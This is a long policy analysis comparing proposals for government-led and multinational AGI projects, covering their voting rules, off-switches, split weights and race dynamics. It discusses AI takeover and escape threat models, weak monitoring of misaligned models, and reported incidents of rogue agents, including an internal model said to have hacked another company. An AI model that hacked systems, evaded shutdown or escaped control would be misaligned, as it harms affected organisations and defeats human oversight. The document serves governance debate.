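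A regulator could, however, do much of the slow work beforehand, such as deciding which test results should stop a training run. The Project needs an early start too. Aschenbrenner wants a couple of years to secure the labs, prepare officials and get a merged organisation working, and says that things will be far more chaotic if the government steps in only at the end. Yet he expects the government to act late. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941. If the government repeated this delay, it would have neither working rules nor a working project when the intelligence explosion began.

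Aschenbrenner doesn't think the merger requires the government to nationalise anything, and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar. The labs would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

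Military uses would stay with the government. Once the danger had passed, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner points out that this arrangement would leave more in private hands than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

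### A forecast that is just falling due

He presents this mainly as a forecast. He says the Project will come "whether we like it or not", and the open questions are when it starts and how competent it is. But he also recommends it, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start would be better. Combining a forecast with a recommendation makes his position hard to argue with, because he can tell anyone who objects to the plan that it is coming anyway.

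Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, it is too early to call the forecast wrong, and some events so far fit it.

In June 2026 President Trump said of the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) takes this to mean that Trump is open to partial government ownership, which Senator Bernie Sanders also favours. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), on 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" and inaugurated an "Era of Super Intelligence".

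Days later, Trump took a more substantial step. After meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a task force on AI, CBS News reports in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. It is to consult religious organisations, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). By mid-October, the task force had told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

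The national security state is getting involved roughly when Aschenbrenner said it would, but its task force is still far from The Project. The leading labs remain separate, competing companies, and they build the models, not the task force. Part-ownership wouldn't change this by itself, since a government can hold shares in a company without deciding when it trains its next model. The task force members named in these reports are all American officials, so allies have no visible part in it.

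### Two tiers of allies

For Aschenbrenner the American project is inevitable, while the coalition around it is something the United States still has to bring about. The inner tier would be an alliance of democracies that develops superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and agreed to use the weapon only by mutual consent. *The Project* lists what the members would bring:

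- Britain has Google DeepMind.
- Japan and South Korea have their parts of the chip supply chain.
- NATO members and other close democracies have a broad industrial base.

Taiwan isn't on the list, despite its chip factories. DeepMind belongs to an American company, so it's doubtful how much of it Britain could offer or withhold.

Aschenbrenner describes what these allies would give much more clearly than what they would get. They would contribute their best scientists and every available chip, but the large data centres would be in the United States. In return, he mentions close coordination on safety and military matters, and "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. He does not specify any votes, shares or right to use the finished models. If the consent rule of the Quebec Agreement carried over, Britain or South Korea could veto an American attack with superintelligence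 on a third country. That would be a real check, but it is hard to imagine the United States granting it to some thirty NATO governments.

The coalition would make all other countries, including non-democracies, an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its international inspectors. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that accepted. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about how they deploy AI, and accept restrictions on uses that could also be military.

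Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. In *Situational Awareness* he proposes waiting until the United States is clearly going to win, then offering China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. Unlike Amodei's terms, these would let the Communist Party go on ruling as it does, which should make them easier to accept. But they would also leave Chinese citizens under the kind of surveillance that Aschenbrenner gives as a reason for winning the race.

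Oddly, this scheme would require safety commitments from states in the outer tier, which would have no superintelligence projects. Aschenbrenner says the inner-tier states, which would be building the most dangerous systems, would coordinate on safety, but he names no rule that any of them would have to follow. O'Keefe's plan, by contrast, starts by requiring members to regulate their own developers.

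### Three months' delay, or a race

Aschenbrenner worries about loss of control, though much less than about superintelligence serving authoritarian regimes, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog. Safety is still one of Aschenbrenner's arguments for The Project. Competing labs might all race through the intelligence explosion, and any lab that slowed down would fall behind. If they merged, they could slow down together and use part of any lead they had to work on safety. They could also build and test new systems in a data centre without outside connections, where a misbehaving model would be less likely to escape.

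A merger would remove one source of haste, the rivalry between American companies. The rivalry with China would remain, and The Project exists to win it. Aschenbrenner makes one person, with one chain of command, responsible for building AGI fast, putting the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of chips, weeding out spies, fending off Chinese attacks, and preventing a rogue superintelligence from seizing control. He proposes no separate body to guard against a rogue superintelligence, and no reviewer who reports to anyone outside that chain of command.

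He gives an example of the decisions that would follow. In his example, measurements of a system's alignment are ambiguous, nobody really understands what is going on any more, and there are signs that the next generation might go wrong. The leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months to be more confident that it is safe. Then they receive an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion.

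Aschenbrenner doesn't say what they should do, only that such trade-offs need a serious chain of command. If superintelligence is handled like the nuclear arsenal, the president presumably decides. The advice would be lopsided, and no adviser would have the task of arguing for delay. An intelligence chief with a large agency can tell the president what China has taken and how fast it is moving. The case for waiting would rest on an ambiguous measurement by researchers inside The Project, and it would reach the president through a director whose job is to finish first.

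The theft isn't obviously a reason to hurry, either. China would now have a copy of the system whose measurements look doubtful, and would be using it, probably with less caution, to build the next one. If the system is misaligned, carrying on would add an American disaster to the Chinese one, but if it is sound, waiting three months might lose the US the race. The right choice therefore depends heavily on whether the system is aligned, which the tests didn't settle. The people best placed to judge that would be experts who understood the tests and had no stake in the schedule. Aschenbrenner could have given such experts a right to brief the president without changing much else in the plan.

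### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so suppliers would have to fill these orders before others.

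The recommendation mentions neither safety nor allies, although the commissioners' introduction calls for a US-led coalition to align trade and investment policies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, favors sharing the lead in quantum technology with "key allies and partners" but names only American institutions and companies for AGI.

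The chapter doesn't make much of a case for urgency, either. It puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models, and cites an estimate that Chinese firms are about five years behind in mass-producing the best processors. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence for this in the 793-page report and found that it mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. He also noticed that the report defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear when the programme would have reached its goal.

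In February, Axios (2025) asked two commissioners whether people might lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had it, and would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". His reply addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it, though he added that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront and discuss. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, said he would be more concerned if America were complacent while China surged ahead.

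Kuiken had a better argument for acting early. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on a warning from the intelligence agencies. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised many people in Washington. But the Commission didn't explain why it preferred racing to AGI over other ways to prepare for surprises, such as better intelligence or tighter export controls, which it also recommended.

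In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong reported for Reuters that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy. Kuiken said it had largely left the contracts to the executive branch. No single national AGI programme has followed so far, but private investors have provided money on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. At their peaks, those projects each cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, that is roughly the yearly sum committed to Stargate, a private data-centre project centred on Texas.

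Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Los Alamos scientists had reason to worry about who would use their weapon, but a bomb could not pursue aims of its own. An advanced AI might, and that difference matters a great deal for loss of control. A programme copied from theirs would include guards, secrecy and first claim on scarce supplies, but Congress would have to add an office to check whether the AI follows instructions.

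## A project owned jointly by allied states

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, allied states would contribute scientists and chips to an American project, but the plan doesn't mention giving them a vote on what it does. William MacAskill's January 2026 proposal for the research organisation Forethought would give allies shares, votes and access to the off-switches. The project would build AGI and later superintelligence, and its members would stop training comparable systems anywhere else. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

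Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that several governments should be in charge because, if the project succeeds, its governing board could become a world government without anyone intending it. If developers can align AGI at all, somebody has to decide what to align it to, and by default that would be the board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would command systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anybody else from building a competitor.

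MacAskill thinks a single country in that position, including the United States, could slide into dictatorship. He expects partners to insist on checks because each fears the others. He also thinks the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want autocratic power than one leader picked at random. Forethought prefers democracies to a global body partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. The share was 31 per cent in the countries likely to join the project, which is still a concern because those countries are supposed to supply the checks.

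In a footnote to the LessWrong version of the Forethought proposal, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about it since drafting it. He now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion will be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of the work as research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue. But MacAskill wrote out shares, voting rules and a draft treaty, so readers can check whether the rules would do what he wants.

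### What Intelsat was

In May 1961, with the Soviet Union ahead in the space race, President Kennedy promised Congress a worldwide satellite system as well as a moon landing. The United States led in communications satellites and could have built the network alone. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries to win them over in the Cold War, and a network it imposed alone would have been worse propaganda than a shared one.

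The project moved quickly. Congress passed the law in August 1962, and two years later the United States signed an agreement with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The members owned it in proportion to what they paid in. An American company called Comsat managed it, and other companies built the satellites under contract.

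The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes at the start. Later joiners could never hold more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share would always stay above half. But on fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points on some of these matters. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so on those matters the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members settled most things unanimously.

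Intelsat appeals to MacAskill because the United States agreed to share satellite communications, a strategic technology it could have kept to itself. The United States accepted the arrangement because it kept control of most decisions. Its allies accepted because they got the technology, a say in a few important matters and a promise of better terms later. In 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to transfer management away from Comsat, the American company that had been running Intelsat.

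The United States may find it harder to make a believable promise of later concessions on AGI than it did on satellites. Everybody at the Intelsat talks expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so they could believe it would concede more later. Forethought concedes that an American lead in AGI might grow instead, which would give Washington less reason to trade away its later influence. MacAskill's interim treaty would also have to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and by then the strongest member might not need the others' consent.

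In another respect, America's partners would start out stronger than in 1964, when they had little satellite technology that the United States needed. Today it relies on them for chips. The military comparison is less favourable, because armed forces set up their own satellites and left Intelsat to carry mostly commercial traffic, whereas governments would want AGI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research. A reader on LessWrong argued that the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of nuclear energy after the Second World War, failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun, as the AGI race arguably has.

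The 1964 agreement dealt with the consequences of a satellite breakdown in a single article, under which no member owed another compensation. That was reasonable when the worst outcome was a failed satellite and some lost telephone calls, but a misaligned AGI could keep operating and do harm far outside the project.

### Members, outsiders and the limit on training

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the chip supply. He leaves Taiwan out, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later, though Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". He invites China and the EU as non-founding members, and lets companies worth more than $1 trillion buy shares without votes. He admits that the founding group is unjust to most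 of the world's population, but thinks the United States would refuse anything much broader.

Members promise not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the project approves. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The limit is about fifty times higher, and the project could change it. Applicants for approval must also accept oversight to verify that the new model will not be able to do much AI research by itself.

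In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill singles out this ability because it could set off an intelligence explosion, which might quickly take developers from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence that is very hard to control. He would rather restrict this and a few other dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, than ban all large models. He would encourage AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis or negotiating treaties, because it could help governments keep up with other advances in AI.

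Enforcement looks feasible while only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. The project could periodically audit a model's abilities during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. As one reader pointed out, defining the forbidden ability is harder. MacAskill compares this to defining financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. He concedes that someone might train a permitted model further into a prohibited one, and that this problem might be too hard to solve.

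Countries that don't join can be "in good standing" if they verifiably stay below the training limit and don't attack members, including by cyberattack. They can buy access to some of the models, trade in AI products, and receive a share of the profits, and members promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that don't meet these conditions lose all AI-related trade. China could meet them without becoming a democracy, which makes the offer milder than Amodei's. But it would still have to give up frontier training while its main rival held more than half the shares in the project that continued it.

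### Counting the votes

Countries vote in proportion to their shares. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders get 15 per cent together, or just under 2 per cent each if they split it evenly. MacAskill reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, and the project sells the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. MacAskill intends this because it lets the project move quickly and makes it easier to win support for it in Washington.

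Major decisions need two-thirds. They include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values developers train into it, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who is in good standing, and any change to the treaty. If countries bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would need another 14.7 points, which is nearly everything the other founders hold. But the shares that companies buy carry no votes, and this changes the result:

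| Who can vote | Total voting points | US share of the vote | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy all 23 points, and the reserved 10 points carry no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The last row is there because MacAskill doesn't make clear whether countries in good standing vote with their reserved shares. He mentions influence over decisions only as one of the benefits of membership.

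The United States holds 52 points, so it reaches two-thirds of the vote once 22 points carry no vote and only 78 remain. This could happen even if no company ever invests, because the project sells its shares in stages and none of the 23 points will have been sold at the start. Unless unsold shares carry votes, the United States would begin with 67.5 per cent of the vote and keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one point. Decisions on the choice of company, the limits on the AI's values and the project's safety policy would probably come up in that period. The United States could also amend the treaty by itself.

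Intelsat's rule would have prevented this because it set the threshold above the largest member's votes, so the United States always needed another member's support, however the shares changed. MacAskill's proposal guards against it differently, by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. But the draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement and calls only for two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably a mistake, since he presents the draft as a plain-English version of the same proposal, but most of the allies' influence depends on that requirement.

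Suppose the project has finished a model and the safety tests are ambiguous. The United States wants to deploy it, and the other eight founders want to wait three months. With the founders' test, the eight would get their delay, because any four of them could block deployment, with perhaps 7.5 per cent of the shares between them. Under the current treaty text, the United States could deploy the model alone in the early period, or later if companies had bought nearly all the shares on sale. Even if countries had bought all those shares, the eight would need more than 18 extra points from other countries to stop deployment.

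The two-thirds rule favours caution in one way, because members who want to deploy have to win the vote. If the United States has doubts, the others cannot outvote it.

MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include pausing a training run. Unless members added it, a simple majority would decide, which means the United States could decide alone. He also doesn't define "deploy". If the word covers only release to customers, the United States could use a new model to design its successor without other members' agreement, even though AI research is the ability that worries him most.

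The United States could license its own companies to train above the limit over the objections of all eight partners, because approving outside training isn't on the list either. None of the eight could get a licence for its own companies if the United States objected. A reader on LessWrong complained that the Five Eyes would hold 67 per cent and could overrule everybody else. That figure is the combined share of all nine founders, but if one of the five can reach two-thirds alone, the complaint understates how concentrated control would be.

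These numbers also weaken MacAskill's argument about the median leader. Because the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, the median vote would always be American. On ordinary decisions, the moderation he expects from a group of democracies would have to come from other members persuading the United States.

### Off-switches and split weights

MacAskill adds two physical checks on the United States that are not in the treaty text. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to off-switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

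He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of the fifth degree. The project could choose a fifth-degree curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the decryption key, then give each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five would learn nothing, because for every possible key, some such curve passes through their five points.

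This protects a stored model better than a running one. The chips that run a model need its weights in a usable form, so a government that seized the data centre after six founders had agreed to start the model might get a working copy. The off-switches are meant for that case. MacAskill says he worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

The switches might also help guard against the AI itself, although MacAskill doesn't justify them that way, and a founder could use one without winning a vote. But a government would notice soldiers taking over a data centre, whereas spotting a misaligned model takes constant monitoring and someone whose job is to decide when the evidence is bad enough, and MacAskill provides for neither. Using a switch would also be too late if the model had already copied itself to computers outside the project.

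He thinks the United States would plausibly refuse the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other founders could still deprive an American takeover of some computing power. The milder version would protect much less against a misaligned model running on American-owned chips, because the other eight founders couldn't destroy them.

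### How the draft treats loss of control

The treaty's definition of a "safe" model lists the risk of losing control before the risk of helping terrorists. The project must also follow a *responsible scaling policy*, in which a developer commits in advance to take certain safety measures, or to stop, if its models reach certain levels of ability. The policy needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, and MacAskill gives no deadline and no rules for the time before it exists.

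Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision. If those agreements include the scaling policy, members who believed the project had broken it would need two-thirds of the votes to act, and the United States could block them. MacAskill does not specify a body to run the tests, a budget for them or an official who could hold a model back. The only experts he gives a formal task are those on the committee that would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived.

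His main answer to loss of control is to get far enough ahead of competitors that the project could slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. To build that lead, he would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over the pace. He expects much more safety work to get done once AI can do research, so he wants the extra time to come after that point. He also admits that a multinational bureaucracy might be incompetent enough to let AI take over.

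Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had described a US-led project with allies and companies sixteen months earlier. In his version, national regulators would assess the risks of large training runs and could eventually block a run or the release of a finished model. An international agency would monitor the regulators, and countries outside the system couldn't import advanced chips. In MacAskill's plan, the organisation that licenses other developers is also trying to build AGI, and nobody licenses its own training runs. Belfield's arrangement would correct this if the allied project also needed the regulators' permission.

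### A partnership without the United States

Given MacAskill's vote shares, some of America's allies might prefer a project of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo in November 2025, and its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. The project's members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power, but too small to keep up with the frontier alone. This definition excludes the United States and China. The memo leaves the exact membership open, though its examples are largely European.

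Abecassis and colleagues worry that a country relying on American or Chinese models risks having its data copied, its access cut off or its terms of trade worsened. If it avoids those models, it may fall behind economically and militarily. The memo treats the United States and China as the same kind of problem, and its aim is sovereignty rather than victory over a rival. The partnership would strengthen its members' armed forces, but Abecassis and colleagues don't think it has to dominate the frontier to be worthwhile.

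The partnership would start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up for this with talent and better algorithms. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers who left for American companies long ago, whom the partnership would have to "call home".

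Whether the members could afford the project depends on which forecast is right. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year, which would make it about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could probably raise the smaller sum, but they could not raise the larger one without something like a war economy. Even with enough money, they would still depend partly on the United States, because the plan assumes that they can keep buying advanced chips, mostly from American companies.

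In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues present safety mainly as a way to attract researchers and customers. They want "responsible AI development" to be a strategic goal, which they expect to appeal to researchers who distrust secretive companies. They think customers such as hospitals, banks and governments would pay for reliable AI. The partnership could also put more money into trustworthy behaviour because it wouldn't have to chase short-term profit. But they don't name a body to test the models or set out a procedure for withholding one, and they want a governance structure that makes decisions fast. Their safety provisions are weaker than those in MacAskill's draft, which at least requires a scaling policy.

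The two plans could still fit together. MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and he lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats they could make. Abecassis and colleagues also expect frontier models to be useful leverage in later negotiations. European governments considered the same tactic before joining Intelsat, but dropped the idea of a rival satellite system because their technology was too far behind. If the bridge powers got close enough to the frontier to be taken seriously, one of the first things to ask for would be that the treaty include the founders' test.

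## The view that racing a rival is the greater danger

The physicist Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks democracies would gain nothing by building superintelligence first, contrary to what most of the plans so far assume. Tegmark (2024) called Amodei's entente strategy a delusion in *The Hopium Wars*, which came out the same month as the strategy.

### A race that nobody can win

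In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the competition for AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. He gets there in three steps:

1. If the West races to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety to go faster.
2. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
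3. AI that is smarter than people, and that nobody controls, will end up in charge whichever country built it.

As Tegmark points out, Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think such an AI could take over. They just don't expect to lose control of theirs.

So the argument depends mostly on whether a way to control AGI will be ready in time. Tegmark thinks this highly unlikely. He says companies mainly train models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret one, because a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner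 had used its plan.

Events since then have mostly supported him. In July 2026 the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, treats the incident as a sign of severe misalignment. In September, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training over concerns about rogue agents. These failures are much smaller than a takeover, but developers who can't reliably contain today's models have little basis for promising to contain far stronger ones.

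Still, the race is a suicide race only if the winner is almost certain to lose control of its AI. If the chance of losing control were 10 per cent, racing would be an appalling gamble, but the winner would probably survive and might be glad to have won. A government could accept that gamble if it thought the alternative was worse. One LessWrong commenter made this point under Tegmark's essay, guessing that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. The second figure is a guess about Amodei's opinion, but people who agree about the danger of AI could still disagree about racing if they differ on how likely authoritarian rule is.

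Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. He would develop it at full speed but hold AGI back until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. For comparison, a jet engine has less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour. His plan could start without a treaty. The United States and China each regulate drugs and aircraft for their own benefit, and he thinks they could do the same with AI, then jointly press other countries to follow.

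This would work if both governments believed they couldn't control AGI. A government that trusted its engineers to control it would see the standard mainly as a delay. Regulators would also struggle to say what counts as a tool, since Tegmark's definition depends on whether people can control a system rather than what it can do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, and regulators would have to decide whether such a system is still a tool.

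### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if what advocates of a race believe is true, racing defeats its own purpose. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

Advocates of racing have to assume two things. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think the technology would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to survive, since a government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.

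Suppose, then, that the United States starts such a project. China would see a threat to its survival, and would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Amodei's stated aim of military superiority gives it grounds for worry. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid this risk:

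- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
- China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

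Better security doesn't solve the problem. The United States doesn't get far ahead if Chinese spies can steal the research, but stopping them gives China more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overpower the Chinese armed forces could presumably also overpower the American ones. If its abilities grew suddenly enough to leave every rival behind, its developers would have very little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Even if the methods worked, the few people commanding the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier.

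War is probably the least certain of the three dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also list war, defeat and loss of control as the risks of racing, but they give reasons to doubt that a state would strike first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think this would change if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively.

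Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who says explicitly that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. An advocate of racing can avoid the argument by supposing that the advantages arrive gradually, but then rivals could keep up and coming first would matter much less. The argument is harder to apply to Amodei's chip controls, because Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence, and one could defend export controls on that basis alone. But Amodei also wants the coalition to scale up quickly, and the argument does apply to that part of his plan.

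### How much trust restraint would need

Many people who dislike the race think it is inevitable because they picture it as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

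They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Here is what one state would get:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman print the 2 and the 0 in each other's places. Read in the usual way, that would make holding back the best choice even against a rival who races, which contradicts their own explanation.)

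If the probability that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work. Inspectors would only have to make the rival's compliance reasonably likely, not prove it.

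The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a government is confident that it can control superintelligence, so it values winning alone at 9 instead of 2, and thinks that falling behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0. It would then need to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement about cooperation therefore depends on the disagreement about control. Katzke and Futerman can stay neutral on how likely loss of control is only because they also count war and the end of democracy as harms of winning.

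They give another example to show what an agreement must achieve. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. Anything that lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if Washington considered only the national interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

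### Would China stop, and could anyone check?

Supporters of the entente have three practical replies. The simplest is that China will not stop. Rendall and colleagues answer that China may not be racing yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even Washington has been inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

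The qualification "in public" matters because a government planning to win by surprise would not announce it. China's present behaviour is also weak evidence of what it would do if superintelligence looked a year away. But if China isn't racing yet, American planners who assume a race is under way may help start one, and it would then be much harder to stop.

The reply about verification is stronger. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that satellites could spot them. They also expect it to be separate from the rest of the economy, which would let inspectors check it without learning many other secrets. Arms control has often failed because states must reveal enough to prove they are complying, but not so much that they expose themselves to attack.

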